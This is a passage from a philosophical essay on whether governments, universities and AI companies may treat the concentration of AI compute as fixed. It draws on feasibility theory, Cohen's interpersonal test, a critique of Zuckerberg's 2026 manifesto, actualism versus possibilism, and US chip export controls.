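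The possibility of a seizure of power is the hardest reason to weigh. Several of the steps leading to it are speculative, Hadshar puts no probability on the outcome, and dispersing compute would block only some of the routes. But the harm would be so great and lasting that even a modest chance of preventing it matters a great deal. This possibility is a very strong reason to stop any one group from gaining more compute than everyone else combined, and a much weaker reason to even out the shares of companies that are all far below that level.

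## When an unequal distribution counts as fixed

Someone can have a strong reason to reduce concentrated control over compute without having a duty to do it. Many philosophers accept that "ought" implies "can", meaning that nobody has a duty to do what they cannot do. Someone proposing rules for AI might therefore treat the present distribution of compute as fixed. If five companies own most of the chips and nobody can change that, the only remaining question is how those companies should behave.

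This argument depends on what "can" means, which political philosophers discuss under the name of feasibility.

### An agent, an outcome and circumstances

In *Justice and Feasibility*, Gilabert (2017) treats feasibility as an agent's power to bring about an outcome in given circumstances. An agent has this power if they can try to bring about the outcome and it would occur if they tried.

On this definition, the claim that compute inequality is fixed is incomplete unless it specifies an agent and, because circumstances change, a time span. A university can't alter Google's share of the world's chips by next summer, but Google can. A large state could do things in ten years that it couldn't do in one.

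People can also easily credit an ability to an agent that doesn't exist. *Understanding Political Feasibility* (Lawford-Smith 2012) gives the example of a vineyard whose grapes must be picked before they rot. A fruit-pickers' union could pick them in time, unlike a single picker. A crowd of strangers isn't an agent, because it has no way of deciding together. By the same reasoning, "humanity could share out the chips more evenly" doesn't identify anyone who could do so.

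According to Gilabert, bringing something about involves deciding, acting and succeeding, and an agent can fail at any of these. Suppose a small state wants a public computing centre. Its governing coalition might be unable to agree on one, the state might find no engineers to build it, or it might build the centre and find that researchers still rent from a hyperscaler because the public machine is too slow. "It isn't feasible" could describe any of these failures, but each needs a different remedy.

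Feasibility also requires that the agent can try. Gilabert imagines a man with a severe phobia who sees a spider about to attack his helpless friend. The man would easily brush it away if he decided to, but he can't bring himself to decide. Gilabert hesitates to call the rescue feasible for him and suggests that the man would do better to call for help.

### Hard and soft constraints

Feasibility can be a yes-or-no matter or a matter of degree. Hard constraints, such as the laws of logic and physics, make an outcome impossible. No union can win every worker in a country a wage above the national average, and no treaty can give every country an above-average share of compute. Soft constraints, such as law, culture and economic conditions, only make success less likely, and people can change them. For example, unionising workers is harder in a very individualistic country than in one with a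 strong tradition of solidarity.

On Gilabert's view, only hard constraints cancel a duty. Soft constraints affect which course to choose. Suppose strikers are fairly sure to win a 10% rise and very unlikely to win 20%. If they are desperately poor, they should probably ask for 10%, whereas better-paid workers could reasonably risk asking for 20%. The larger rise is more desirable in both cases, and nothing has shown it to be impossible.

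The line between the two kinds of constraint is less clear than this suggests. Lawford-Smith recognises that some hard constraints apply only to a particular agent or at a particular time. Someone who speaks only English can't give a speech in Portuguese this afternoon, but she could enrol in a class. Likewise, a state that can raise no more than $50 million can't build a gigawatt data centre this year. It therefore has no duty to build one this year, but that doesn't settle what it should do over the next ten years.

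Treating an unequal distribution as fixed is sometimes legitimate. Gilabert notes that Rawls designed his principles for societies with moderate scarcity. Scarcity is a soft constraint, since it has been much worse in the past and could be again, but Rawls could reasonably treat it as settled for modern societies in the foreseeable future. A university choosing a cloud contract for the coming year can treat the hyperscalers' shares in the same way, because nothing it does that year will noticeably change them. A government writing a ten-year plan for compute has more power and more time, so before treating the shares as fixed it would have to show that they will stay the same whatever it does.

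Some philosophers turn degrees of feasibility back into a yes-or-no test by counting an outcome as feasible if the agent's chance of success would meet some threshold. Gilabert resists this as a general policy because it hides differences between options on the same side of the threshold. It can also hide duties. Suppose a psychopath credibly threatens to kill your son unless you draw the jack of hearts from a shuffled pack. Your chance is 1 in 52, and you plainly ought to pick a card. Similarly, there could be a duty to try to stop a small group from seizing power with AI even if the attempt would probably fail.

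### What would be best and what to do

Gilabert distinguishes evaluative from prescriptive judgements, which people often confuse. Evaluative judgements rank outcomes as if the agent could bring about any of them, while prescriptive judgements identify what to do given what is feasible, after weighing everything else that matters.

Compute could be distributed under one of three arrangements. In the first, companies sell to whoever pays most. In the second, companies still own the chips, but hospitals and universities have a legal right to buy access on fair terms. In the third, there is also enough public compute that nobody depends on a few suppliers. If the third is best and the first is worst, a state that can achieve only the first or the second this decade should pursue the second. The absence of the third would then be an injustice in the evaluative sense, because something better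 is missing, but not in the prescriptive sense, because nobody has failed to do what they could and should have done.

Gilabert gives several reasons to keep the third arrangement in mind. A ranking helps people choose among the remaining options when the best one is out of reach. It also prepares them to act if the best option becomes available, and prompts them to look for ways to make it available. And it affects how people should treat each other in the meantime: those who benefit from an imperfect arrangement should be rather humble about it.

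He also warns against giving up a principle because one way of carrying it out has failed. His example is socialism, which many people reject because central planning was inefficient and oppressive, although planning was only one attempt to put socialist principles into practice. Similarly, if a national computing centre wasted money, that would be a reason not to build another like it, but it wouldn't show that dependence on a few companies is acceptable. A legal right of access might still work.

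### Duties to prepare

When an outcome is out of reach or very unlikely, an agent may still have what Gilabert calls a dynamic duty, a duty to change its circumstances so that the outcome becomes more achievable later. Workers campaigned for the vote before they had much chance of winning minimum wages and safety laws, and then used their votes to press for these protections. To have such a duty, an agent needs dynamic power, the ability to do something now that affects what it will be able to do later.

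Dynamic duties can justify choosing an option that is worse in the short term. Suppose a state can either sign a cheap long lease with a hyperscaler, which would give researchers more compute at first, or build a small public machine, which would train engineers and create an agency able to run a much larger one. A state that considers only the immediate benefits will sign the lease. But building the machine may be the better choice if independent public capacity is valuable enough and the state cannot reach it any other way.

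That "may" reflects several limits. An agent should compare paths by how good their results would be, how likely those results are, and how much harm would be done on the way. Gilabert rejects some plans that make things worse now to make them better later, because they sacrifice some people's rights for other people's benefit. An intermediate stage can also become permanent. The small machine might never grow once it has a staff and a budget to protect. Some paths risk catastrophe, and where the stakes are very high and nobody can estimate the probabilities, Gilabert suggests choosing the path whose worst outcome is least bad. He doesn't accept ignorance as an excuse for inaction, since research can often reduce it and inaction has uncertain results too.

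A dynamic duty can also require an agent to reduce its own power. Gilabert's example is a state giving up nuclear weapons. A company that could come to hold most of the world's compute might have a similar duty.

### Waiting or acting now

Preparation takes time, and an opportunity can disappear while an agent prepares. Here is an example in which all the numbers are invented.

A small state wants the hyperscalers to accept a binding right of access for its hospitals and universities. If it demands this now, it has a 0.05 chance of success. If it first spends two years finding allies and hiring lawyers and engineers, its chance rises to 0.40. But each year there is a 20% chance that the opportunity closes, perhaps because the companies have leased out their spare capacity for a decade. The chance of success if it waits is:

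0.8 × 0.8 × 0.40 = 0.256

This is about five times the chance of success from acting now. To find the yearly risk at which the answer changes, call that risk *q*. Waiting is better as long as

(1 − *q*)² × 0.40 > 0.05

which means that (1 − *q*)² must be greater than 0.125, and *q* less than about 0.65. The state should act now only if the yearly risk of losing the opportunity is above about 65%.

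The comparison so far does not include what hospitals and universities lose during the wait. If the right of access would be useful for ten years from today, acting now gives an expected 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 years of benefit, while waiting two years gives 0.256 × 8, or about 2 years. Waiting is still much better, and would be worse only if the right would be useful for less than about two and a half years from today.

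The state might be able to try both. If a failed demand now didn't reduce its later chances, its total chance of success would be 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.256, or about 0.29. But a failed demand often does reduce them, because it warns the other side or uses up goodwill.

If the state waits two years without preparing, its chance of success falls to 0.64 × 0.05 = 0.032, which is worse than acting today. It also can't keep postponing, because after the first two years, another two would be worthwhile only if they raised its chance from 0.40 to more than 0.40 ÷ 0.64 = 0.625. Politicians who say "not yet" should be able to say how they are preparing and roughly when they will stop waiting.

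### The feasibility frontier

*Political Ideals and the Feasibility Frontier* (Wiens 2014) offers a different analysis, based on the production possibility frontier in economics. That frontier marks the limit of what an economy can make with its labour, materials and technology. Wiens extends the idea to politics by counting institutions, skills and motivation as resources. People can convert some of these resources into others, or invest them to get more later. An outcome is feasible only if people could attain, in these ways, a stock of resources sufficient to bring it about. Meeting this condition doesn't prove that an outcome is feasible.

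Wiens stresses that an agent has to meet all the requirements together. A state might be able to afford the chips, the power connection or the staff for a public data centre, but not all three. This point is useful against arguments that only show that each obstacle could be overcome on its own.

He also objects to treating economic and institutional constraints as merely soft, because there must be some limit to the money, skill and political will that people can gather, even if nobody knows where it is. He is surely right that a limit exists, but one that nobody can locate is a poor reason for declaring a particular goal impossible.

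Wiens thinks dynamic duties make no sense on his account, because a goal that a state can reach by first building up its resources is already feasible. Gilabert replies that this is a difference in terminology. We can say that someone who enrols in a Portuguese class is gaining a new ability, or that speaking Portuguese was already feasible for her through the class, but either way she has to enrol. This seems right, and the worked example leads to the same conclusion in both vocabularies.

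Wiens's doubts about long-range goals are more troubling. He thinks people can't predict whether a very different society is feasible, because too many causes interact. Getting as close to the ideal as possible isn't safe either. According to the economic theory of the second best, when one condition of an ideal can't be met, meeting all the others may not be best. For example, splitting the hyperscalers into fifty companies might be good if there were many chip suppliers. With very few suppliers, fifty small buyers might negotiate worse prices than five big ones and pass the cost on to their customers. Wiens recommends studying actual failures and their causes instead of aiming at ideals.

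This affects which dynamic duties are plausible, though it doesn't rule them out. Training engineers and keeping contracts short would help a state in many possible futures. Spending ten years' budget on one detailed vision of a just compute economy would be much harder to defend.

### A firm that could share but won't

Suppose a hyperscaler has 100,000 H100-equivalents that it hasn't promised to anyone. It could let a public research body allocate 10,000 of them. It has the staff and software to do this and would remain very profitable, but it refuses because it would earn more by selling the capacity to a frontier developer.

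The philosopher David Estlund has argued that unwillingness of this kind doesn't cancel a requirement. *A Multifunctional Account of Political Feasibility* (Carey 2025) quotes his point that dancing like a chicken in front of your boss is easy, though you will almost certainly never do it. A person is able to do something if they would tend to succeed by trying and not giving up. By this test, the firm is able to share its chips.

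Estlund goes further, arguing that a requirement can survive even when people can't bring themselves to meet it, as with someone too selfish to stop littering. Gilabert thinks the litterer can stop but won't. He adds that nobody can intentionally do what they can't will to do, so if "ought" implies "can do", it also implies "can will". Gilabert's argument is more convincing, but it doesn't excuse the firm. Its board regularly votes on how to use its capacity, and nothing like a phobia prevents it from voting for this.

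To distinguish a firm that is unwilling to share compute from one that is unable to, Stemplowska (2016), in *Feasibility*, proposes asking whether any conceivable incentive would lead the agent to try and probably succeed. The incentive need not be one that anybody could offer, so eternal beauty would count. If an agent refuses only because it thinks the action wrong, she asks what it would do without that belief. She also distinguishes cost from difficulty. For her, cycling a friend from Oxford to Heathrow is difficult but not costly, while kissing a frog is costly but not difficult. A company that sells compute for a living would hand over 10,000 chips for a high enough price, so sharing them is feasible, and costly rather than difficult.

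Wiens's view doesn't help the firm, though it might seem the most sympathetic of the rival views because it includes motivation among the limits on what is feasible. He mentions a former Indian civil servant who said that it wasn't feasible for India to go beyond voluntary cuts in greenhouse gases, since this would severely constrain growth. The firm can't say the same about its own growth, because Wiens counts options as infeasible on grounds of motivation only if people find themselves incapable of choosing them, and preferring a larger profit doesn't make the firm incapable of choosing a smaller one.

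A chief executive might be in a different position. If the board would dismiss anyone who proposed sharing, her proposal is unlikely to succeed, however hard she tries. The board's opposition limits her power without reducing the firm's.

In *Feasibility as deliberation-worthiness*, Southwood thinks the purpose of feasibility judgements is to identify which actions are fit for an agent to deliberate about, meaning those the agent could settle by deciding. Hitting a bullseye a hundred times in a row while blindfolded doesn't qualify, since even success would be a fluke. Sharing the chips qualifies for the firm's board but not for the university, which can only decide whether to ask, bargain or campaign.

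Southwood supports this view with the example of a pianist, Alarice, who could easily play "Chopsticks" if she tried but whose trauma makes trying impossible. She is a counterexample to accounts based only on what would happen if someone tried. Gilabert's added condition, that the agent can try, seems to avoid this problem. Southwood also asks why Stemplowska sets aside moral beliefs but not fears, and suspects that one can't draw that line without already knowing which actions are fit to deliberate about. This is a fair criticism of Stemplowska's definition, though it doesn't affect how the definition applies to a firm whose only motive is money.

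Southwood remarks that when people wrongly judge something to be infeasible, they stop deliberating about it, so they are especially unlikely to discover their mistake. This applies directly to claims that a distribution is fixed.

The firm could also make itself unable to share, for example by leasing out all its spare chips for ten years. Southwood says that many philosophers doubt that "ought" implies "can" because of cases like this, such as someone who burns a borrowed possession and then can't return it. Carey replies that we blame such people because they could have done the right thing earlier. Most of the puzzle goes away once we specify when the firm was able to share. It can't share in year three, but it is responsible for that because it signed the leases in year one, when it still could have shared.

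### People who can't act together

The analyses differ more when the agent is a scattered group. Stemplowska imagines three billion people all touching their noses next Tuesday. Every one of them would succeed if they tried, so a test based on trying makes this highly feasible, which is absurd. She adds a knowledge condition, under which the people involved must be able to know what to do, or at least that someone needs them to do it, without learning it from the incentive itself. Ten thousand universities and small firms might weaken a hyperscaler by all moving their business on the same day. But this isn't feasible until they can find one another and agree on the day, and until then none of them is at fault for failing to do it.

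Large companies can't use the same excuse. Stemplowska discusses a case of Estlund's in which a patient will die unless one doctor operates and another stitches the wound. Each goes golfing whatever the other does, and surgery without stitches would only make the death more painful. She concludes that if the doctors can't communicate, and each has good reason to expect the other to be absent, saving the patient isn't feasible and neither has failed to do what was required. Two hyperscalers that each say they would share compute if the other did can make that conditional offer in public, or ask a government to bind them both.

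Stemplowska's approach is less helpful for choosing between actions that are unlikely to succeed. For simplicity, she assumes that an action is feasible only if the agent has at least a 50% chance of succeeding, though she doesn't insist on that figure. By that standard, the small state's demand was infeasible even after preparation raised its chance of success from 5% to 40%.

### Planning around someone else's refusal

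The firm's refusal doesn't excuse the firm, but other people still have to take it into account. For Lawford-Smith, an agent's own motivation doesn't affect what is feasible for that agent, while other people's motivation is a soft constraint on it. In 2012, she observed that Kim Jong-un could easily let North Koreans leave, but that it wasn't very feasible for Australia to take them in because he wouldn't let them go.

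Carey explains why this is not a contradiction. People use feasibility judgements for several purposes, including assigning blame and predicting what will work. Campaigners against the death penalty may know that voters care more about its expense than about human dignity. They would be irresponsible to plan as if voters were better than they are, but they can still think that voters ought to be better. Likewise, a small state should not base its research budget on a hyperscaler's generosity. It can treat the hyperscaler's refusal as a fact in its plans without conceding that the refusal is acceptable.

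The firm can't use its own refusal in quite the same way, because it chooses whether to refuse. G. A. Cohen's interpersonal test, which asks whether an argument still works when spoken by the people who make its premises true, relies on this difference. There are exceptions, such as Gilabert's example of a gifted party leader who has good reason to think that power will corrupt her and might rightly step down in favour of someone less talented. But she should also try to become less corruptible and change the party's rules to make corruption harder. A firm that expects to be tempted to cut off its poorer customers has a similar reason to sign contracts now that would prevent it from doing so.

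## When those who could change the distribution cite it as a given

Imagine that someone has kidnapped a child, and a family friend advises the parents as follows:

1. Children should be with their parents.
2. This kidnapper will return the child only if the parents pay him.
3. So the parents should pay him.

There are reasons not to pay, such as the risk of encouraging other kidnappers, but with so much at stake the friend may well be right. If the kidnapper telephones and gives the same argument himself, both premises are still true and the conclusion still follows. But he can't offer the argument to the parents as a justification, because he is making the second premise true and has no acceptable reason for doing so.

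Cohen (1991) used this example in *Incentives, Inequality, and Community* to examine an argument for low taxes. In 1988 the British government cut the top rate of income tax from 60% to 40%. Defenders of the cut said that talented people work harder at the lower rate, and that the poorest end up better off as a result. Cohen doesn't dispute this. He imagines well-paid managers telling a poor person that if the tax goes back up, they will work less and she will suffer for it. She can ask why they would work less, when they would still be much richer than she is. They can't reply that high pay is necessary to help the poor, because they make it necessary by choosing to work less without it.

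Most arguments for a policy include a prediction of how people will behave under it. Cohen says that a policy has a comprehensive justification only if this behaviour is itself justified. An argument passes his interpersonal test if it could justify the policy when any member of society presents it to any other. If some people can't use the argument because they can't justify their predicted behaviour, it doesn't provide a comprehensive justification, even when others present it. A policy without a comprehensive justification may still be right. Laws against crime lack one, since they are necessary only because some people do what they shouldn't, but nobody concludes that we should repeal them.

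A speaker fails the test only if the premise depends on what the speaker is willing to do. So Cohen asks whether the rich are unable or unwilling to work as hard at 60% tax, and he thinks they are mostly unwilling. He excuses people whose work would make them miserable without the extra money, because for them high pay is compensation. He also accepts the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's criticism that people can't summon every motive at will, just as some runners reach their best times only when they have someone to race against.

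Cohen adds that the further back one looks for the causes of a situation, the more possibilities one finds "that were closed by human choice." A public hospital might give better care to patients who pay high fees and spend some of the money on everyone else. This helps poor patients, but only because other people are already rich enough to pay. The shortage of memory for AI chips is similar, since it comes partly from past decisions by suppliers and their largest customers. Those suppliers and customers are among the people who should explain why other options are gone, even though knowing the causes doesn't bring those options back.

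### One sentence, four speakers

Consider the sentence "compute will stay concentrated, so policy must work within that."

When a hyperscaler says that a few companies will keep control of most of the compute, it is stating an intention as if it were a forecast. The honest wording would begin "we will keep control of most of the compute." Cohen noticed British academics doing the same thing when they argued for higher salaries by saying "Academics will go abroad" instead of "We'll go abroad." The hyperscaler's claim is an excuse unless the company can add a good reason for keeping control. It may have one, for example that a particular buyer would be dangerous, but then that reason, not the prediction, has to justify keeping control. The company can fairly treat some things as given, such as nearly all AI chips coming from one manufacturer.

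A government that licenses chip exports or new data centres doesn't own the chips, so it can only predict what companies will buy, but its licences help to determine where chips go and who can build. Suppose it refuses a licence to sell chips to a foreign university, then advises the university to rent from one of its own companies because no chips are available. This is close to the kidnapper's argument, because the government is citing a shortage that its own refusal helped to cause. A good security reason for refusing would be an important difference, but the government has to give that reason rather than just point to the shortage.

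When a middle-sized state says that control over frontier compute will stay concentrated, it is mostly predicting what others will do. Cohen recalls that British ministers in Harold Wilson's time justified some economic policies by how foreign bankers, the "gnomes of Zurich," would react. Nobody expected the government to ask the bankers to justify themselves. A middle-sized state can similarly take the behavior of American companies as given when it makes plans, but it can't treat its own decisions that way. A minister who says that dependence on one supplier is inevitable, and then signs a fifteen-year exclusive contract with that supplier, is making a small part of the prediction come true.

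For a university setting next year's budget, the concentration of compute is a constraint. If a student complains that a few companies shouldn't hold so much compute, the university can truthfully answer that it has nothing to do with how compute is distributed. The same answer would be absurd from a hyperscaler, which holds much of that compute and could change who has access to it.

The university has justified only its own budget, not the distribution it has to work with. In *Prime Justice*, Estlund describes justice as sometimes "a way in which things can be right even though things have gone wrong." If neighbours selfishly compete to divert water from a stream, dividing the water impartially would be just, but it wouldn't erase their selfishness. Similarly, a university can run a fair queue for scarce compute without correcting any wrong behind the scarcity.

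Cohen's test also assumes that the speakers owe one another explanations, as members of a community do. He leaves open how far such a community extends. If it stops at national borders, as some people think, a foreign company owes a middle-sized state no more explanation than the gnomes did. A company that says it is building AI for everyone would find this defence harder to use.

### Zuckerberg's manifesto

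Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, made that claim in August 2026 in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*. He argues that the main danger from superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, is that a few people or institutions will control it. In his example, someone who had the only superintelligent lawyer could win in court even when in the wrong, but trials would be fairer than they are now if everyone had one. He doesn't think a single benevolent system could replace this balance, because people's values conflict and no system could serve them all.

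His remedy is to distribute AI widely. Meta would offer free versions to billions of people, build agents that pursue each user's goals instead of the company's, and provide a private mode that Meta couldn't see into. He says that nobody, himself included, should decide alone how superintelligence is deployed, and he is giving Meta's independent directors the power to approve the safety criteria for releasing models.

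This is a serious position. It closely resembles the argument that several comparable AI systems can check one another, and cheap services for billions of people would address much of the complaint about fair shares.

Zuckerberg writes that "there will always be a finite amount of compute," and infers that people will keep many of their jobs because compute will have more valuable uses. For users who want more than the free version, he promises an auction that will keep prices as low as possible and direct capacity to whatever people "collectively find most valuable." He also says that Meta, other frontier laboratories and cloud companies must together build enough compute to keep up with self-improving AI, while committing the "significant majority" of that compute to people's own goals.

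Zuckerberg takes for granted that some scarcity of compute will remain and that companies like his will decide how to handle it. He doesn't treat the total amount of compute as fixed. Meta's guidance for 2026 was $115–135 billion in capital spending, according to InvestmentNews' *Zuckerberg’s AI vision collides with Meta’s $135bn spending reality* (2026).

In *Zuckerberg's AI Manifesto Lost it at Compute* (2026), Ellen Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers, objects to this. She points out that every personal agent Zuckerberg promises will depend on the few companies that control the chips, and that those companies will decide how to divide compute between users and their own research. She summarises his assurance that they will distribute it widely as "trust us," and argues instead for binding rules on access, public compute and disclosure.

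Goodman is right that Zuckerberg would have independent directors check the release of models but proposes no check on how Meta divides its compute. The auction doesn't provide one, because Meta would still decide how much capacity to put into it. An auction also measures value by what people will pay. If an advertising company bids $1,000 for an hour of computing and a rural clinic bids $100, the company wins, even if the clinic's patients need the hour far more. Like the fee-paying hospital, the auction may be a sensible arrangement given who is already rich, but that isn't evidence that the starting point was fair.

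Zuckerberg's argument fails the interpersonal test especially clearly, because he supplies the moral premise himself. Cohen observes that the more firmly someone holds the principle in such an argument, the less willing they should be to make its factual premise true. Zuckerberg holds that concentrated power over superintelligence is dangerous, and he controls a company that owns about a tenth of the world's AI compute. Anyone he addresses can reasonably ask why he and a handful of others should decide who gets that compute.

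### The excuse from competition

Zuckerberg could answer that he doesn't control the outcome, and in this he does differ from the kidnapper. If Meta gave up its compute, Google or Amazon would take its place, leaving the distribution as concentrated as before, and Meta would have lost its chance to do anything better. He calls AI probably the most competitive industry in history and says that even a two-month lead is extremely valuable. He thinks any laboratory that doesn't let AI use a lot of compute to improve itself will inevitably fall behind.

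The strength of this defence depends on what the company would be giving up. If it decides not to buy 100,000 chips when supply is sold out, they go to the next customer in line, who is quite likely to be another very large company. Concentration hardly changes, and the defence succeeds. But if the company buys the chips and lets a public body allocate them, rivals don't get them and so can't cancel the effect.

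Google's quarter of the world total, for example, comes to about 4 million H100-equivalents. If Google let public bodies allocate a tenth of these, the share controlled by the five hyperscalers would fall only from 71% to 68.5%, but the 400,000 H100-equivalents could give 400 universities 1,000 each. One company can therefore make a large difference to people who now have very little compute, even though it can't end concentration alone.

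Sharing would also slow the company's research. Tadepalli's model, in which progress depends on research compute raised to the power 0.45, can be used to estimate roughly by how much. A developer that gave away a tenth of its research compute would progress at 0.9^0.45, or about 95%, of its previous speed, and so lose about 17 days a year. If AI systems did all the research, it would lose a tenth of its speed, or about five weeks a year. By this estimate, it would take between 20 months and three and a half years to fall two months behind a rival that shared nothing. A small lag could grow, however, if customers left and revenue fell. This risk is greater for a company short of cash, and InvestmentNews reports that Meta's free cash flow fell by 91% in a year, to $784 million in the second quarter of 2026. Sharing can therefore put a company at a competitive disadvantage, sometimes one too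 large to expect it to accept alone, but competition doesn't make sharing a modest amount impossible.

Cohen answers the claim that nobody controls the outcome alone with the example of a large band of kidnappers. One member could truthfully say that his leaving would make little difference to the child, but this doesn't justify his staying. Cohen argues that if it would be wrong for one person to bring about a result, being one of many who bring it about doesn't justify taking part, though each may be less responsible. He thinks this holds even if the members aren't organised.

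The analogy is imperfect, because a kidnapper who leaves the band loses only his part of the ransom. A company that shares while its rivals don't might lose its position to someone worse. Its situation may look like this, with two companies that can each share a tenth of their compute or keep it all:

| | Rival shares | Rival keeps |
|---|---|---|
| **Company shares** | second best for the company | worst |
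| **Company keeps** | best | third best |

Each company does better by keeping its compute, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that both shared. This gives a company a reasonable excuse for not sharing alone, but not for opposing a rule that would make both share, since it would prefer that outcome to the present one. If it opposes the rule anyway, and has no other objection to it, then something other than competition is keeping it from sharing.

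Even if competition law prevents companies from agreeing among themselves on how much capacity to sell, they can still ask the government for a rule that binds them all. Whether a company does this is one way to check if it means what it says about its rivals. Goodman writes that Meta has been "instrumental" in keeping the US government from enacting binding regulation of this technology. If so, Meta can't blame its rivals for the lack of a common rule. But her charge concerns regulation in general, and a company could oppose one bill and support another. Zuckerberg plainly thinks companies can take common steps when they want to, since he encourages other laboratories to copy Meta's new board structure and proposes that they all give the government early versions of their models.

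Foreign rivals further complicate matters, because an American law wouldn't bind Chinese laboratories. Zuckerberg warns that the United States could lose its lead if American models are delayed by even a month. His warning is a better argument against slowing releases than against sharing chips, since chips shared with American universities would stay in the country.

### Acceptable reasons for keeping more

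Cohen accepts that everyone may pursue their own interests to a reasonable extent, even when this leaves the badly off worse off than they need to be. Estlund (1998) argues in *Liberalism, Equality, and Fraternity in Cohen's Critique of Rawls* that this concession permits much more than Cohen thought. If self-interest is sometimes acceptable, then so is acting out of affection or for other moral purposes, and these motives can produce a lot of inequality without any selfishness.

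In one of his examples, Paul earns $30,000 a year running a small restaurant. He dreams of being a doctor in a poor area and would happily do it for about the same pay. But his brother Peter, who keeps house for them both, wants to be a musician, and they could afford this only if Paul earned $100,000. Paul therefore refuses to become a doctor for less. Poor patients get his help only if he becomes much richer than they are, yet he doesn't seem to have done anything wrong.

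A developer could defend keeping its compute in a similar way. It might be using the chips to study diseases or make its models safer, or it might owe the capacity to customers who have already paid. Some of these are good reasons. Estlund widens the range of acceptable justifications, but he still requires one, and he agrees that nobody may pursue their own interests without limit. A medical project that needs a tenth of a company's chips doesn't justify keeping the rest. A company also has no life or brother of its own, as Paul does, so its claim must come from the people it serves or employs. Estlund suspects that protecting equal political influence may limit economic inequality more strictly than the principle Cohen was discussing. In *Utopophobia*, he dismisses "complacent realism", the kind of theory that never criticises people for how they actually behave.

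*Cohen on Rawls on Incentives and Equality* (Narveson 2012) makes a more radical objection. Jan Narveson, a libertarian philosopher, agrees that the argument from incentives fails for anyone who begins with equality as the standard of justice. He made the same point in the 1970s, with an imaginary rich man who finally admits that he doesn't care very much about justice. But Narveson concludes that we should give up the standard. In his view, people are free to hold out for a better offer, and a shop that takes customers from its rivals by charging less doesn't harm them the way brigands harm people by burning down their houses. He complains that Cohen assumes the value of equality without arguing for it.

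On this view, a hyperscaler is nothing like a kidnapper, because it bought its chips, while a kidnapper has no right to the child. This difference is important, and Cohen accepts that there are major differences of this kind. He says his criticism doesn't apply to people who claim to deserve their wealth or to be entitled to it. His target is the argument that avoids such claims and relies only on what will happen otherwise. A company that says "these are our chips" has therefore stopped citing concentration as a given and is defending its control as a right, which is a more honest and more controversial argument.

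The case against concentrated control doesn't depend on valuing equality either. Someone who cares only about liberty can still fear a seizure of power, and perhaps domination too. Narveson's objection is strongest when the only issue is unequal shares, as when a start-up wants cheaper chips.

### Gathering compute now and sharing it later

A developer might accept all this but say that it has to gather compute now, because otherwise someone worse will, and that it will share the compute once its position is secure. Zuckerberg's plan to build first and commit most of the capacity to the public partly fits this pattern. A developer that makes this promise treats its own future conduct as a known fact, and philosophers disagree about when anyone may do that.

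Philosophers usually discuss the problem through the case of Professor Procrastinate, which *Oughts, options, and actualism* (Jackson and Pargetter 1986) made well known. A friend's new book needs a reviewer, and the professor is able to write a better review than anyone else. But if he accepts, he will keep putting it off and never finish, and having no review is the worst result. If he declines, someone else will write an adequate one. The question is whether he should accept.

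Possibilists say he should accept, because accepting is part of the best course of action open to him. Actualists say he shouldn't, because they judge each option by what he would actually do, and if he accepted there would be no review. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019), the two sides can agree about what he is able to do while disagreeing about whether his own predictable failings should count when he decides.

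The developer's best option is to gather compute and then share it. The second best is to leave the compute to a wider range of buyers from the start, and the worst is to gather it and keep it. If the developer would in fact keep what it gathered, actualists say it shouldn't gather the compute, while possibilists say it should gather the compute and share it.

Possibilism and actualism both have awkward results. Under possibilism, a company should make a promise that it will go on to break, even if doing so leads to the worst outcome. Under actualism, a company can use its own bad character as an excuse. Suppose a public research body asks a company for 10,000 chips, and the company replies that it had better refuse, because it would take the chips back before its next big training run and leave the researchers stranded. If the prediction is accurate, actualists must agree that the company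 should refuse, even though it could let the researchers keep the chips.

Jackson and Pargetter, who are actualists, try to soften this by saying that what someone ought to do depends on which options are being compared. The company ought to lend the chips and leave them alone when the options are everything it could do over the whole period, but it ought to refuse when the only options are to lend or refuse today. It can still meet all its obligations, because if it were going to leave the chips alone, it would have no reason to refuse.

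In *Knowing Yourself—and Giving Up on Your Own Agency in the Process*, Baker thinks that this doesn't match how people really use "ought," and that ordinary morality is inconsistent here. We expect people to plan around their weaknesses, as when someone who overeats keeps no junk food in the house, but we don't let them justify one wrong by saying that they would otherwise have freely chosen a worse one. Baker is asking whether people may treat their own will as part of the situation they face. The kidnapper who regretfully reports that the child won't be coming home sounds odd because he treats his own will that way.

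Outsiders don't have this problem, since for them the developer's future conduct really is something to predict. With invented numbers, suppose that gathering and sharing is worth 10 to the public, leaving the compute to others is worth 4, and gathering and keeping is worth −5. If *p* is the probability that the developer will share, the public should welcome its plan only if

10*p* − 5(1 − *p*) > 4

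which means that *p* must be greater than 0.6. Past behaviour is some evidence about *p*. Zuckerberg promises that Meta will "resume" releasing some open models, which implies that it had stopped, so at least one of its earlier habits of sharing didn't last.

The developer can affect *p* by binding itself now, for instance with a contract that gives a public body the right to allocate part of its compute from a fixed date. Actualism requires this if the developer would otherwise keep all its compute and there is no better way to prevent that. Surprisingly, possibilism may not require it. The encyclopedia describes Apathetic Andy, who will give money to charity tomorrow only if he spends tonight reading moral philosophy. He could play video games tonight and still give the money, so possibilists have to permit the games, even though he won't give anything if he plays them. Possibilism may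 likewise permit the developer to skip the contract, because it could still share its compute without one.

A third group of philosophers, called securitists, count as present options only what an agent can ensure now. Their view applies well to companies, because directors change. A board that sincerely resolves in 2026 to share compute in 2030 doesn't thereby ensure that the company will, since different people may be in charge by then, with different shareholders to satisfy. The board can, however, sign a contract that commits the company to sharing. Until it does, any statement that the company will share in 2030 is a prediction about what other people will decide, and the public has no reason to treat it as a commitment.

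## Who is able to change the distribution

A company or government can fairly treat the distribution of compute as a given only to the extent that it can't change that distribution. The US and Chinese governments, the companies that supply chips and the largest buyers can each change part of it, but at very different speeds. An export rule can stop a shipment within days, while a new chip factory takes years to build.

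### The course of American export policy

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department sharply restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. The controls covered the chips, computers containing them and chipmaking equipment, according to *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) by the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which licenses exports. They also limited the help Americans could give China's chip industry and extended American rules to more goods made abroad, according to Berkeley Lab's *U.S. Drops New Export Controls* (2022).

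A Chinese company that couldn't buy the chips could still rent them in another country. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that since 2009 the Bureau of Industry and Security had not treated cloud computing as an export. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* lists third-party computing among the options that remained open to China.

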